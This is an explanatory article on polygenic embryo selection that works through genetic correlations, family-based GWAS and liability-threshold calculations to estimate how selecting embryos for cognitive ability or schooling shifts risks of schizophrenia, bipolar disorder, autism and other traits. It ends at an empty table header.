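Volunteer bias can create a false correlation or hide a real one. Suppose education and health are unrelated in a population, but people join a study only if they are well educated or in good health. The less educated volunteers will then be unusually healthy, so education will be correlated with poor health in the study. *Family-GWAS* reports patterns for cognitive performance, ADHD and household income that fit this kind of sampling, although natural selection or rivalry between siblings might also contribute. Comparing children with their parents removes the bias associated with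 the parents' genes, but probably not the bias from the participants' own reasons for enrolling.

### What remains within families

A family-based GWAS adds the parents' DNA to the usual calculation:

trait = a × child's copies + b × father's copies + c × mother's copies + everything else

When a father carries one copy of a variant and the mother carries none, about half of such couples' children inherit it, by chance. The direct effect, a, is the average difference between the children who inherited the variant and those who did not. Ancestry, upbringing and the parents' choice of each other are the same in both groups. If a parent's DNA is missing, software can partly reconstruct it from the children's.

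Direct effects still include the effects of neighboring variants on the same chromosome, as a couple needs them to, but exclude correlations between chromosomes. They retain a little of the effect of partner choice. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* explains that partner choice also creates some correlation between variants on the same chromosome as chromosomes exchange segments over the generations.

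In the table, the first row comes from *Family-GWAS* and the others from the MoBa study.

| Pair of traits | Genetic correlation among unrelated people | Genetic correlation after controlling for parents |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling and body mass index | −0.29 | −0.07 |
| School test results and years of schooling | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| School test results and body mass index | −0.16 | −0.07 |
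| School test results and smoking | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| School test results and height | 0.12 | 0.06 |

UCLA Health's *UCLA-led study finds genetic links between traits are often overstated* had named schooling and body mass index as a pair whose overlap probably reflected mating patterns. The family estimate of their genetic correlation is −0.07, with a standard error of 0.045, so it is compatible with zero. Partner correlations account for 15% of the variation in genetic correlations estimated from direct effects, compared with 41% for population effects. This drop supports the mating hypothesis, though parental effects could explain some of it.

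The MoBa figures may understate the correction. The study controlled for the parents' DNA in its own GWAS of the children, but it compared the results with outside GWAS of unrelated people, which still contain the biases.

Most genetic correlations do not shrink sharply in family analyses. *Family-GWAS* examined 30 traits and found 22 pairs whose genetic correlation clearly changed. Correlations with body mass index mostly stayed similar, except for the one with schooling. In MoBa, a few estimates grew stronger, such as the one between children's depressive symptoms and years of schooling, which went from −0.20 to −0.26, a change well within the margin of error. Standard errors in MoBa were about 38% larger in the family analysis, so only large changes can be detected.

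Estimates for schooling shrink the most, which complicates the previous section's comparison between cognitive and non-cognitive factors. Demange and colleagues calculated those correlations from population effects, and the non-cognitive ones are the most vulnerable to this shrinkage.

### Thousands of shared variants and almost no correlation

A genetic correlation near zero can mean that two traits have unrelated genetic causes, or that they share thousands of variants whose effects cancel out. Rheumatoid arthritis and Crohn's disease share many regions of the genome, but a variant that raises the risk of one often lowers the risk of the other, and Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues found a genetic correlation close to zero.

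*Bivariate causal mixture model quantifies polygenic overlap between complex traits beyond genetic correlation* (Frei, Holland and colleagues, 2019) describes MiXeR, a program built to tell the two situations apart. MiXeR assumes that every variant affects neither trait, only the first, only the second, or both. It searches for the sizes of these four groups and the typical effects that best reproduce the z-scores of two GWAS. It estimates how many variants are in each group but does not identify which variants belong to which group.

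For schizophrenia and years of schooling, MiXeR estimated about 8,300 shared variants. Another 2,500 affected only schooling, and practically none affected only schizophrenia. Yet the genetic correlation was 0.06 according to MiXeR and 0.08 according to LD score regression. Among the shared variants, the effects on the two traits correlated at just 0.071, and the overall figure follows from the counts:

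0.071 × 8.3 ÷ √(8.3 × 10.8) = 0.06

If the effects follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, a correlation of 0.071 means that about 52% of the shared variants affect both traits in the same direction. Roughly 4,300 variants would then raise both schooling and schizophrenia liability, and roughly 4,000 would raise schooling but lower the liability. Earlier work had identified 25 regions associated with both traits, and 16 of them had opposite effects, which is the favorable combination for parents.

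Schooling and height have a larger genetic correlation, 0.16, but share only 1,800 variants. Those variants mostly agree in direction, with a correlation of 0.52.

The counts are approximate and include only the stronger variants, which together account for 90% of the heritability that common variants explain. In simulations where the GWAS were too weak, the program sometimes found overlap that did not exist. Van der Meer, Hindley and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Genetic Landscape of Psychiatric Disorders With the MiXeR Toolset*, recommend at least 100,000 people for traits that involve this many variants. MiXeR also uses population effects, so family background may add some variants to the schooling side. Partner choice is a poor explanation for the canceling, though, because it would push the shared effects in one direction.

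Because of this canceling, choosing embryos for schooling would barely change schizophrenia liability on average across many couples, but the result can differ from couple to couple. One couple may carry mostly variants that raise both schooling and schizophrenia liability, and their top-ranked embryo would tend to have a higher liability.

### Reading a reported correlation

Anyone who comes across a genetic correlation in a company's report or a news story can ask:

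- What did the researchers measure, and which way does the scale run? A high reaction time is a bad result, so a negative correlation with it may be good news.
- How large is the standard error? Two standard errors on either side give the plausible range. For depressive symptoms in Norwegian children and depression in the outside GWAS, the family estimate of 0.15 has an error of 0.08, so the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.3.
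- Do the figures use direct effects, and for both traits? If not, and one of the traits is schooling or income, the correlation between siblings is probably weaker.
- Do partners resemble each other across the two traits? The average share that mating could explain is about a quarter, but it varies too much to subtract as a standard discount.
- How reliable are the diagnoses? In Border and colleagues' simulations, three generations of mating plus 5% wrong diagnoses were enough to reproduce nearly the whole published correlation between ADHD and depression.
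- Who took part? An estimate from well-educated British volunteers may not apply elsewhere. In the Chinese sample of *Family-GWAS*, direct effects accounted for more of the variation in schooling than population effects did, the reverse of the European result.
- If the correlation is near zero, has anyone looked for effects that cancel out? Besides MiXeR, researchers can use a method called LAVA, which estimates the correlation separately for thousands of regions of the genome.
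- How heritable is the second trait, and how accurate is the score? A correlation of 0.3 may go with a large change or a negligible one, depending on both.

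## Calculating how selection on one score changes another trait

Geneticists call the average change in a trait that nobody selected on a correlated response. When a couple takes the embryo with the highest score out of n, it is the product of three numbers:

correlated response = expected maximum of n × spread of the score among siblings × within-family effect of the score on the trait

Only the last factor, the score's effect on the trait, differs from trait to trait. The same formula therefore gives both the gain in ability that the parents are paying for and the side effects on body weight or the liability to a disorder.

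### The gain in ability

The formula follows from a simple model of siblings. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) models each embryo's score as the average of the parents' scores plus the embryo's own deviation from that average. All the embryos share the parental average, so the parents can only choose between deviations. Under random mating, the standard deviation of these deviations is about 0.71 times that of scores in the population.

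A score adds up thousands of tiny effects, so sibling embryos' deviations from their family mean follow a bell curve. A single random draw from a standard bell curve averages 0, the larger of two draws 0.56, the largest of five 1.16 and the largest of ten 1.54. The standard deviation among siblings is 0.71 population standard deviations, so the highest-scoring of ten embryos is on average 1.54 × 0.71 = 1.09 population standard deviations above the family mean.

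The remaining factor is the difference in the trait between siblings whose scores differ by one population standard deviation. For ability, sellers report values up to about 0.45 for current scores. At 0.45, the expected gain over an embryo picked at random is 1.09 × 0.45 = 0.49 standard deviations, or about 7 IQ points. The lowest-scoring of ten embryos is expected to be as far below the mean as the highest-scoring is above it, so the expected gap between them is about 15 points.

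Nucleus's advertised 14.3 points is therefore the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos. Its model explains about 19% of the variation in ability, and the square root of 0.19 is 0.44. Putting 0.44 into the formula gives a gap of 14.2 points for ten embryos and 10.8 for five, almost exactly the figures that Radar Digital reports. Anyone could calculate the advertised number from the 19% and the number of embryos, so it isn't additional evidence that selection works.

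Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, cites an outside estimate of closer to 5 points for the gain over an average embryo. That would fit a batch of four or five embryos, or ten embryos and a less predictive score. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that the gain over an average embryo is the relevant number, because without selection nobody would deliberately transfer the lowest-scoring embryo.

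### A side effect from a measured effect

The simplest way to forecast a side effect is to use an association that researchers have measured between siblings. Suppose they find that a sibling whose ability score is one standard deviation higher has a body mass index (BMI) 0.05 standard deviations lower. With ten embryos, the correlated response is 1.09 × −0.05 = −0.054 standard deviations. A standard deviation of BMI is about 5 points, so the chosen child's BMI would be about 0.27 points lower on average, a difference of less than a kilogram for an adult 1.80 meters tall.

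This calculation works for any mixture of variants the developer put into the score, even if the weights are secret, and it doesn't require a theory of why the score and the trait are correlated. But someone has to compute that score for many siblings and measure the trait in them, and for a rare disorder even a large sample contains few affected people.

### A side effect from a genetic correlation

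For most traits nobody has done such a study, and the forecast has to start from a genetic correlation:

effect on trait Y = effect on trait X × genetic correlation × √(heritability of Y ÷ heritability of X)

Take X as ability and Y as the liability to schizophrenia. Demange and colleagues' genetic correlation for tested ability was −0.22. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis from the 2010s, puts the share of variance in intelligence scores that common variants can explain at a third or more, and Lencz and colleagues give at most about 30% for schizophrenia. The calculation has four steps:

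1. Divide the score's effect on ability by the square root of ability's heritability: 0.45 ÷ √0.33 = 0.78. This is the accuracy of the score, meaning its correlation with the genetic part of ability.
2. Multiply by the genetic correlation: 0.78 × −0.22 = −0.17. This is the score's correlation with the genetic part of schizophrenia liability.
3. Multiply by the square root of schizophrenia's heritability: −0.17 × √0.30 = −0.09. This is the effect on liability itself, in standard deviations.
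4. Multiply by 1.09 for ten embryos: −0.10.

The chosen embryo's liability would be about a tenth of a standard deviation lower than a random sibling's, a favorable side effect.

The accuracy of this calculation depends on several assumptions. The riskiest is that the genetic correlation holds between siblings, because most published correlations come from unrelated people. For schooling and BMI, the correlation fell from −0.29 to −0.07 once researchers controlled for the parents' DNA, so a forecast based on the first figure would be about four times too large.

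The formula also treats the score as a noisy measure of the genetics of ability, with noise unrelated to the other trait. This assumption fails if a developer uses data on schooling to build the score, because the score then picks up some of schooling's own correlations. Londono-Correa and colleagues' results also indicate that a correlation for one kind of test may not apply to a score built from another.

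The two heritabilities and the genetic correlation should describe the same kind of variants, and the heritability of X should fit the score. The first step is a useful check on these inputs because accuracy can't exceed 1. The Infinitesimal uses a sibling-based estimate of 14% for the common-variant heritability of IQ. Combined with the sellers' effect of 0.45, that gives an accuracy of 1.2, so the two numbers can't both be right for the same test. Either the effect is too high or 14% is too low, perhaps because it comes from a noisier test.

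Finally, both methods assume random mating. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), in *What's the use?*, point out that real couples are genetically more alike than randomly matched ones. If partners' scores correlate at 0.2, the spread among siblings is √(0.8 ÷ 2) = 0.63 of the population spread instead of 0.71, and every response shrinks by about a tenth. In embryos that Lencz and colleagues simulated from real genomes, the variance among siblings was below the theoretical value of half the population variance, by about 4% for a schizophrenia score and 14% for a Crohn's disease score, which would reduce the responses by 2% and 7%. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in the genetic correlation.

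### From liability to risk

The liability-threshold model converts a change in liability into a change in the chance of a diagnosis, which is what most parents want to know. It assumes that liability follows a bell curve. If 1% of people are affected, the threshold for the disorder lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Raising someone's expected liability by 0.10 standard deviations has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 2.23, which increases the chance of a diagnosis from 1% to 1.3%.

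| Risk without selection | Risk after liability rises by 0.10 | Relative increase | Extra cases per 1,000 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 30% | 3 |
| 5% | 6.1% | 22% | 11 |
| 20% | 22.9% | 15% | 29 |

The same shift gives a larger relative increase for a rare disorder and more extra cases for a common one. A company can make a benefit look big by quoting the relative change, and a critic can do the same with a side effect. For schizophrenia, the shift of −0.10 lowers a 1% risk to about 0.76%, a relative reduction of 24% and an absolute reduction of about 2 children in 1,000.

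The importance of a change in diagnoses also depends on whether the threshold marks a real difference in health. The newsletter The Infinitesimal gives the example of selecting among ten embryos for low BMI, which lowers BMI by about one point but cuts the number of people above a cutoff of 40 by nearly half, because most of them are only just above it. Someone whose BMI falls from 41 to 40 still has nearly all the same health problems. Cancer has a real threshold, since a tumor either forms or doesn't. The newsletter argues that schizophrenia and autism are more like BMI. If so, an increase in liability makes many people's symptoms slightly worse, and most of the extra diagnoses predicted would be in people who were already close to the threshold.

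### Schooling and bipolar disorder

The best-known published forecast of a side effect is in *Problems with Using Polygenic Scores to Select Embryos* (Turley et al., 2021). Turley and colleagues were responding to a scenario in which parents choose between two embryos, one in the top fifth of scores for schooling and one in the bottom fifth, and the first seems about five times as likely to finish college. The chance that a couple has exactly two viable embryos, one in each of those groups, is less than 3%.

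Turley and colleagues instead compared the highest of ten scores with a random one of the ten. If the ten people came from ten different families, the expected difference would be 1.55 years of schooling. It falls to 1.36 years after adjusting for the different conditions in which IVF patients' children will grow up compared with the adults in the GWAS, and then to 0.53 years when the ten are siblings of European ancestry. The narrower spread of scores among siblings accounts for a factor of 0.71 in the second drop. The remaining factor of about 0.55 is in line with Okbay and colleagues' finding that the schooling score loses roughly half its effect within families. The gains are smaller for other ancestries, at 0.40 years for admixed American, 0.35 for East Asian and 0.23 for African. Turley and colleagues regard all of these figures as best cases because they chose assumptions that favor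 selection.

Selecting on the schooling score would also raise the risk of bipolar disorder from 1.0% to 1.16%, a relative increase of 16%, or one extra case for every 625 children. Under the threshold model, this is a shift of about 0.06 standard deviations in liability, which for ten embryos implies that the score has an effect on liability of about 0.05. Parents could reduce the added risk by also selecting against the bipolar score, but they would lose some of the schooling gain, and the bipolar score is too weak to remove the added risk entirely.

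The Infinitesimal gets a considerably larger number for the same pair of traits, a risk about 1.4 times as high. It assumes a genetic correlation of 0.28, a heritability of 0.20 for bipolar disorder and a perfect predictor of the genetics of schooling. A perfect predictor has an accuracy of 1, so the calculation is short:

1.09 × 0.28 × √0.20 = 0.14

That shift raises a 1% risk to 1.4%. Much of the difference from Turley and colleagues' result probably comes from assuming a perfect predictor, since they evaluated scores that existed at the time. The result also depends on the correlation used. Demange and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.16 between schooling and bipolar disorder, which would raise the risk only to about 1.2% even with a perfect predictor.

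The heritability of schooling does not appear in this calculation, but it does affect how much schooling the parents gain. The newsletter puts it at 4% within families, so a perfect score would add 1.09 × √0.04 = 0.22 standard deviations of schooling, while adding 0.14 to bipolar liability. Selecting on a weakly heritable trait gives parents little of what they wanted, and the side effect on a more heritable trait can be over half as large as that gain.

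### Diseases with opposite genetics

Lencz and colleagues tested the same mechanism in simulations of two diseases with a negative genetic correlation, where lowering the risk of one raises the risk of the other. They generated five embryos for each of a million simulated couples and chose the one with the lowest score for the first disease. They then drew the rest of each child's liability at random to determine which children became ill. Each score explained 10% of the variation in liability, and the two diseases were equally common.

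With a correlation of −0.1, which is typical of the negative correlations between diseases, the risk of the second disease rose by about 6% in relative terms if that disease affected up to 5% of people, and by about 3.5% if it affected 20%. With a correlation of −0.3, the increases were 22%, 16% and 11% for diseases affecting 1%, 5% and 20% of people. The strongest negative correlation the researchers knew of was −0.3, between ulcerative colitis and chronic kidney disease.

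The formula nearly reproduces these results, so anyone who knows the inputs can get a decent forecast with a calculator. Multiplying the expected maximum of five (1.16), the sibling spread (0.71) and the effect of the score (√0.10 = 0.32) gives a fall of 0.26 in liability to the first disease. Liability to the second rises by 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.08, which the threshold model converts into increases of 23%, 17% and 11%.

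In every simulation, the first disease's risk fell by more than the second's rose. This is reassuring for parents who screen for disease, if they consider the two diseases about equally bad and the two are about equally common. If the second disease is much more common, a smaller relative increase can still mean more sick children. The result is also less reassuring for parents who select on ability, because they get no reduction in disease to offset an increase and have to decide how many IQ points would justify a given extra risk.

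### What a single couple can expect

These figures are averages over many couples. For schooling, the average gain is 0.53 years, but Turley and colleagues give a 95% range from a loss of 3.2 years to a gain of 4.2 years.

A similar range can be calculated for IQ by assuming that half the variation in ability is genetic and the rest is particular to each child. The child from the best of ten embryos then has an expected IQ about 7 points above the average for that couple's children, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. The 95% range runs from 17 points below that average to 32 points above it. The chosen child has a 28% chance of scoring below the couple's average, compared with 50% for an embryo picked at random. The Infinitesimal adds that a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average when they retake the test a month later, so a family could hardly notice the gain in one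 child.

Side effects are even harder to see in one family. In the schizophrenia example, the chosen embryo has a lower genetic liability than its siblings on average, but in about 40% of couples its liability is higher than the siblings' average. This is because siblings differ in genetic liability by much more than the tenth of a standard deviation by which selection shifts it. A couple has to rely on the average effect unless they also look at the schizophrenia score, which shows roughly whether their embryo is above or below its siblings' average.

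### More embryos and better scores

The table applies the formula to batches of different sizes. The third column uses an effect of 0.45 on ability. The last column assumes a disorder with a 1% risk and an effect of 0.05 on its liability, which is roughly the size that follows from Turley and colleagues' bipolar figure.

| Embryos | Expected maximum | Gain in IQ points | Risk of the disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
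| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 | 1.05% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.0 | 1.08% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.6 | 1.12% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.3 | 1.15% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.9 | 1.19% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.0 | 1.26% |

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain from selection. Going from two embryos to five doubles the gain, while going from ten to twenty raises it by about a fifth. A couple with ten embryos would need nearly six hundred to double their gain.

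The relevant n is the number of embryos that would lead to a live birth, which is often well below the number in the freezer. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that choosing the top one of ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would have added about 3 IQ points. After allowing for the number of eggs real patients produced, abnormal embryos, failed implantations and miscarriages, the gain was 0.39 points in one group of patients and 0.68 in another. Scores have improved a lot since then, but these biological losses reduce the gain from a good score as much as from a bad one, and they reduce the side effects too.

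Improving the score has no such diminishing returns, because the gain is proportional to the score's effect on ability. But that effect can't exceed the square root of the heritability, which limits the gain. For ten embryos, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the limit at 9 IQ points, based on the variance that common variants explain among unrelated people. The Infinitesimal puts it at 6, based on a sibling-based heritability estimate of 14%. Nucleus projects a gain of 7.2 points, which exceeds the lower limit, so either its projection is too optimistic or that limit is too low.

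Having more embryos raises the gain in ability and the shift in liability by the same proportion, because both are proportional to the same expected maximum. A couple who rank twenty embryos by ability alone get more ability and more of every side effect than a couple who rank five, but in the same ratio. They could use the extra embryos to improve that ratio only by ranking on several traits at once.

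If a new score only tracks the genetics of ability more accurately, selecting on it increases the gain in ability and the change in the other trait by the same proportion. Turley and colleagues warn for this reason that unintended consequences may grow as the technology improves. But the ratio between the two changes can shift when developers change what goes into the score, for instance by adding data on schooling. A forecast made for one version of a score therefore needs redoing when the company updates it.

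## Psychiatric traits correlated with cognitive ability

Bipolar disorder has a genetic correlation of about −0.07 with tested ability and about 0.11 with years of schooling. Choosing an embryo by an ability score should therefore very slightly lower the expected liability to bipolar disorder, while choosing by a schooling score should raise it. Autism's genetic correlations with ability and schooling have the same sign as each other, and so do ADHD's.

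The table gives genetic correlations for six disorders, with standard errors in parentheses. The figures for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder come from *Splitting schizophrenia* (Watson, Zvrskovec and colleagues, 2026), with standard errors calculated from the published p-values. Those for autism come from *Bidirectional genetic overlap between autism spectrum disorder and cognitive traits* (Hope, Shadrin and colleagues, 2023). The figures for ADHD and anorexia are rougher because they come from Demange and colleagues' older model, which implies the schooling figures without estimating them directly. The depression row uses two related traits. The figure for tested ability uses negative affect, meaning how much distress people report, from *Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect reveals shared genetic architecture*, and the figure for schooling uses depressive symptoms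 in Norwegian children.

| Disorder | Tested ability | Years of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | −0.22 (0.02) | 0.01 (0.02) |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.07 (0.02) | 0.11 (0.02) |
| Autism | 0.22 (0.03) | 0.21 (0.03) |
| ADHD | −0.37 | −0.52 |
| Depression (related traits) | −0.19 (0.04) | −0.20 |
| Anorexia | 0.08 | 0.25 |

For schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, the gap between the two columns is several times the margin of error. The small negative correlation between bipolar disorder and ability is less certain. *Bidirectional genetic overlap between bipolar disorder and intelligence* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports almost the same estimate, −0.066, but with a wider margin of error that includes zero.

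The sign of the correlation can even differ between two measures of school performance. Londono-Correa and colleagues cite a study of grades in which a polygenic score for mathematics was associated with lower liability to several disorders, while a score for language was associated with higher liability to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

### Splitting schizophrenia in two

People with schizophrenia score one to two standard deviations below healthy people on many cognitive tests, and they get less schooling than their healthy siblings. Yet several large GWAS found that genetic liability to schizophrenia was correlated with slightly more schooling. Watson and colleagues suspected that bipolar disorder was responsible, because the two disorders have a genetic correlation of about 0.7.

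To check, Watson and colleagues used Demange and colleagues' subtraction method to split schizophrenia into two uncorrelated parts, one shared with bipolar disorder and one specific to schizophrenia. With everything in standard deviations, the fitted model for the genetic part of schizophrenia is:

schizophrenia = 0.679 × shared part + 0.734 × specific part

Squaring the coefficients shows that the shared part accounts for 46% of the genetic variance and the specific part for 54%. The shared part has a genetic correlation of −0.07 with IQ and 0.11 with schooling. The specific part has correlations of −0.24 and −0.06. Putting these into the model roughly reproduces the correlations for schizophrenia as a whole:

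with IQ: 0.679 × (−0.07) + 0.734 × (−0.24) = −0.22

with schooling: 0.679 × 0.11 + 0.734 × (−0.06) = 0.03

The direct estimate of the genetic correlation between schizophrenia and schooling is 0.01, which is within the margin of error of zero. They look unrelated because schooling has two parts that correlate with schizophrenia in opposite directions.

The label "shared" is a little misleading because the model assigns all of bipolar disorder's genetic variance to that part, including any that schizophrenia lacks. The part therefore represents the genetics of bipolar disorder, so its 0.11 can stand for bipolar disorder in the table. Watson and colleagues linked 78 variants to this part. All of them had already reached significance for bipolar disorder, but only 29 had for schizophrenia.

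They then calculated polygenic scores for 381,688 people in UK Biobank. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the specific part had on average 0.13 fewer years of schooling (about seven weeks), and those who scored one standard deviation higher on the shared part had 0.14 more. The ordinary schizophrenia score was not associated with schooling in the full sample. But it was associated with slightly more schooling among the 125,063 participants who also filled in a mental health questionnaire. These participants were better educated on average, so differences in who volunteers for studies may explain some of the original paradox.

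The evidence that the specific part harms cognition more than the shared part does is weaker than the genetic correlations suggest. On UK Biobank's 13-question reasoning test, each standard deviation increase in the score for the specific part was associated with 0.09 fewer correct answers, compared with 0.08 fewer for the shared part.

Richards, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Shared and Nonshared Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorder Alleles on Cognition*, divided the liability differently. They separated what schizophrenia and bipolar disorder share from a remainder that makes one more likely than the other. Their results for schooling match, with shared liability associated with more schooling and the remainder that favors schizophrenia associated with less. But shared liability was clearly associated with lower general intelligence (−0.079 standard deviations per standard deviation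 of score), while the remainder had almost no association (−0.009). They warn against comparing the sizes of these effects because the scores differ in how noisy they are.

Shang and colleagues' data help reconcile the two studies. They identified 37 regions of the genome associated with both bipolar disorder and intelligence. In 21 of them, the version that raises bipolar liability goes with lower intelligence, and 13 of those also affect schizophrenia. In the other 16, the version that raises liability goes with higher intelligence, and only 2 affect schizophrenia. Bipolar disorder thus seems to have one component, shared with schizophrenia, that lowers ability and another that raises it. Watson and colleagues' model combines the two, which brings the correlation with IQ close to zero.

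If common liability to bipolar disorder lowers test performance but increases schooling, the increase must come from something other than ability, such as motivation or curiosity. Selecting embryos on a polygenic score for schooling directly favors those traits, and therefore bipolar liability. Selecting on a score for ability mostly avoids this.

### Creativity, high achievement and psychosis

Some people have long believed that creativity and exceptional achievement are linked to psychosis, the loss of contact with reality that occurs in schizophrenia and sometimes in bipolar disorder. If talent and psychosis share genetic causes, parents who select embryos to increase talent or reduce the risk of psychosis might increase or reduce both.

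Some evidence supports the idea. Watson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with higher polygenic scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were more creative. Londono-Correa and colleagues also found that acquired knowledge correlates with openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity, and with higher liability to both disorders. They single out one variant that raises both schizophrenia liability and knowledge.

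Shang and colleagues describe research using population records in which people with either very high or very low school grades were more likely than average students to receive a bipolar diagnosis later. Another study followed more than a million Swedish men for about 23 years and found that hospital admissions for bipolar disorder of any kind became rarer as intelligence rose. But among men with no other psychiatric diagnosis, both the lowest and the highest scorers had a raised risk, especially those who did best on verbal or technical tests.

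A genetic correlation describes an average, straight-line relationship, so it could miss a psychiatric risk that rises only at very high cognitive ability. This matters little for most couples, because selecting among ten embryos adds about 7 IQ points, which rarely moves a child into that range. It could matter more for parents who are already near that range themselves.

There are good reasons to doubt the stronger versions of the claim. According to Watson and colleagues, Escott-Price and colleagues found that people with higher polygenic scores for schizophrenia had fewer qualifications in UK Biobank, and attributed earlier positive results to small samples and to comparing university graduates with everyone else. All four of Watson and colleagues' polygenic scores were associated with worse reasoning, so any advantage would have to lie elsewhere. The advantages in schooling amount to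 a few weeks. Studies that measure creativity by occupation may also partly measure education and family money, which help people enter artistic professions.

Genetic liability to an illness is also different from having it. In Dolan's (2026) report on the knowledge study, *Genetic risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is linked to specific types*, the study's lead author, Diego Londoño-Correa, stresses that the result does not mean people diagnosed with schizophrenia know more. He is interested in whether antagonistic pleiotropy explains why harmful variants persist, but says the study does not test natural selection.

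The evidence suggests that liability to bipolar disorder overlaps modestly with curiosity, knowledge and persistence in education. Evidence of a similar overlap for schizophrenia is thin, and much of it may reflect the genetics of bipolar disorder.

### Autism

Selection on ability should raise autism liability. Hope and colleagues' correlation of 0.22 is as strong as the one for schizophrenia, but unfavorable for parents who want to avoid a diagnosis. Suppose common variants account for 12% of the variation in autism liability. For the best of ten embryos, with the accuracy of 0.78 used for the schizophrenia forecast, the shift is:

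1.09 × 0.78 × 0.22 × √0.12 = 0.06 standard deviations

That raises a 2% risk to about 2.3%, or 3 extra cases per 1,000 children. The forecast for schizophrenia was about 2 fewer cases per 1,000. Parents may not weigh the two equally, because schizophrenia is severely disabling, whereas autism ranges from profound disability to traits that many people regard as normal variation.

Some genetic variants that raise intelligence also raise autism liability, while others lower it. Using MiXeR, Hope and colleagues estimated that about 11,100 variants affect both traits, with 58% (roughly 6,400) acting in the same direction and the other 4,700 in opposite directions. As with schooling and schizophrenia, the effect of selecting for ability on autism liability can therefore differ from couple to couple. The counts are uncertain because MiXeR could not distinguish the estimated overlap from complete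 overlap, but a separate search for individual genomic regions also found a mixture, with 13 of 19 acting in the same direction.

Autism correlates positively with intelligence, even though about 35% of autistic people have an intellectual disability. One explanation is that GWAS have recruited too many autistic people without such a disability. If so, the 0.22 mainly describes autism without intellectual disability, and selecting for ability would make that kind more likely. The correlation also seems to depend on the type of test. In Londono-Correa and colleagues' analysis, autism liability correlated positively with acquired knowledge but not with reasoning or reaction time.

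Zhang, Grove and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic and developmental profiles of autism differ by age at diagnosis*, studied 18,965 autistic people in Denmark and 28,165 in the United States. Common variants explained about 11% of the variation in age at diagnosis. The genetic correlation between autism diagnosed before age 6 and autism diagnosed after age 10 was only 0.02, though with a standard error of 0.13. This suggests that later diagnosis does not simply mean milder autism. If it did, the same variants should be at work at every age.

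Zhang and colleagues' best model has two genetic factors, one for earlier and one for later diagnosis, which correlate at 0.38. The earlier factor correlates weakly and positively, at around 0.1 to 0.2, with schooling, cognitive aptitude, ADHD and mental health conditions. The later factor has a similar correlation with schooling, but correlates at about 0.5 to 0.7 with ADHD, depression, self-harm and several other conditions.

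Any published correlation between "autism" and ability therefore combines earlier- and later-diagnosed cases, and its value depends on when the participants were diagnosed. In the autism data that Hope and colleagues used, the median age at diagnosis was probably about nine. Selecting on ability would not necessarily raise the risk of ADHD, even if ability is genetically correlated with later-diagnosed autism and later-diagnosed autism with ADHD. Different variants produce each overlap, so ability can go with higher autism liability and lower ADHD liability.

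Common-variant scores miss rare, harmful mutations, which are an important source of autism. Geneticists have found more than 500 of these mutations in autistic people with intellectual disability. Some are copy number variants, which are deletions or duplications of a stretch of DNA. In *CNV-GWAS identifies 14 novel Autism-associated loci and distinct effects on Cognitive Ability*, Poulain, Renne and colleagues (2026) compared 29,696 autistic people with 528,576 others. They had cognitive data for more than half of them, so they could separate the variants' effects on autism from their effects on ability. They found 19 copy number variants that recur in different families and are associated with autism.

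Selecting on the intelligence score does nothing to prevent these mutations, so the embryo with the best score in its batch can still carry one. The same is true of the rare deletions and duplications that consistently worsen cognition in patients with schizophrenia. The forecasts for both disorders cover only the risk from common variants.

### What comparisons between siblings add

All the correlations in the table use GWAS of ability or schooling in unrelated people. The best check on most of them is Liao, Keser and colleagues (2025), *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning*. They calculated polygenic scores for 11 psychiatric disorders in up to 7,764 British twins who had taken cognitive tests between ages 4 and 23. Then they checked whether, within fraternal pairs, the twin with the higher psychiatric score did better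 or worse on the tests.

Autism was the only disorder whose results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. At age 16, twins whose autism score was one standard deviation higher than their co-twin's scored about 0.10 standard deviations higher in general ability (standard error 0.04). This makes it unlikely that family background or partner choice produced the whole correlation.

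Among unrelated people, ADHD had the strongest association with cognitive ability. The correlation strengthened from −0.03 at age 4 to −0.13 at age 23, but most of it came from differences between families, so it may be of little use to a couple choosing between sibling embryos. Anorexia was positively associated with ability, especially verbal ability, but this association also came mostly from differences between families.

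The sibling results for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were mixed. Twins with higher schizophrenia scores did worse on spatial tests at 19, as expected. Those with higher bipolar scores did better on verbal tests at 12, contrary to the small negative correlation in the table. Neither result was statistically significant after correction.

Depression showed no association with ability within or between families, but other studies do find one. *Causal Impacts of Psychiatric Disorders on Cognition* used Mendelian randomization, a method that treats variants strongly associated with one trait as a natural experiment to test whether that trait affects another. It estimated that depression liability lowers cognitive performance by 0.083, with a 95% range from 0.014 to 0.153, but a version of the method more robust to pleiotropy found no significant effect. *Polygenic Risks for Mood Disorders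 and Economic Well‐being*, which combined six Finnish cohorts with 20,121 people, found that people with high depression scores were less likely to have higher education and, less certainly, that people with high bipolar scores were more likely to have it. In the whole sample, 38% had higher education, and the rate differed by 4 to 6 percentage points between the top and bottom tenths of scores.

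Liao and colleagues tested whether a psychiatric score predicts cognitive ability, but parents need to know whether a score for ability predicts psychiatric traits. Shared direct genetic effects should produce an association in either direction, though a weak psychiatric score can fail to detect it. Many of the effects were no larger than the statistical error, so finding no association is not good evidence that none exists.

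The next table combines the correlations with the sibling evidence.

| Disorder | Expected risk when selecting on ability | Expected risk when selecting on schooling | Confidence in the ability forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
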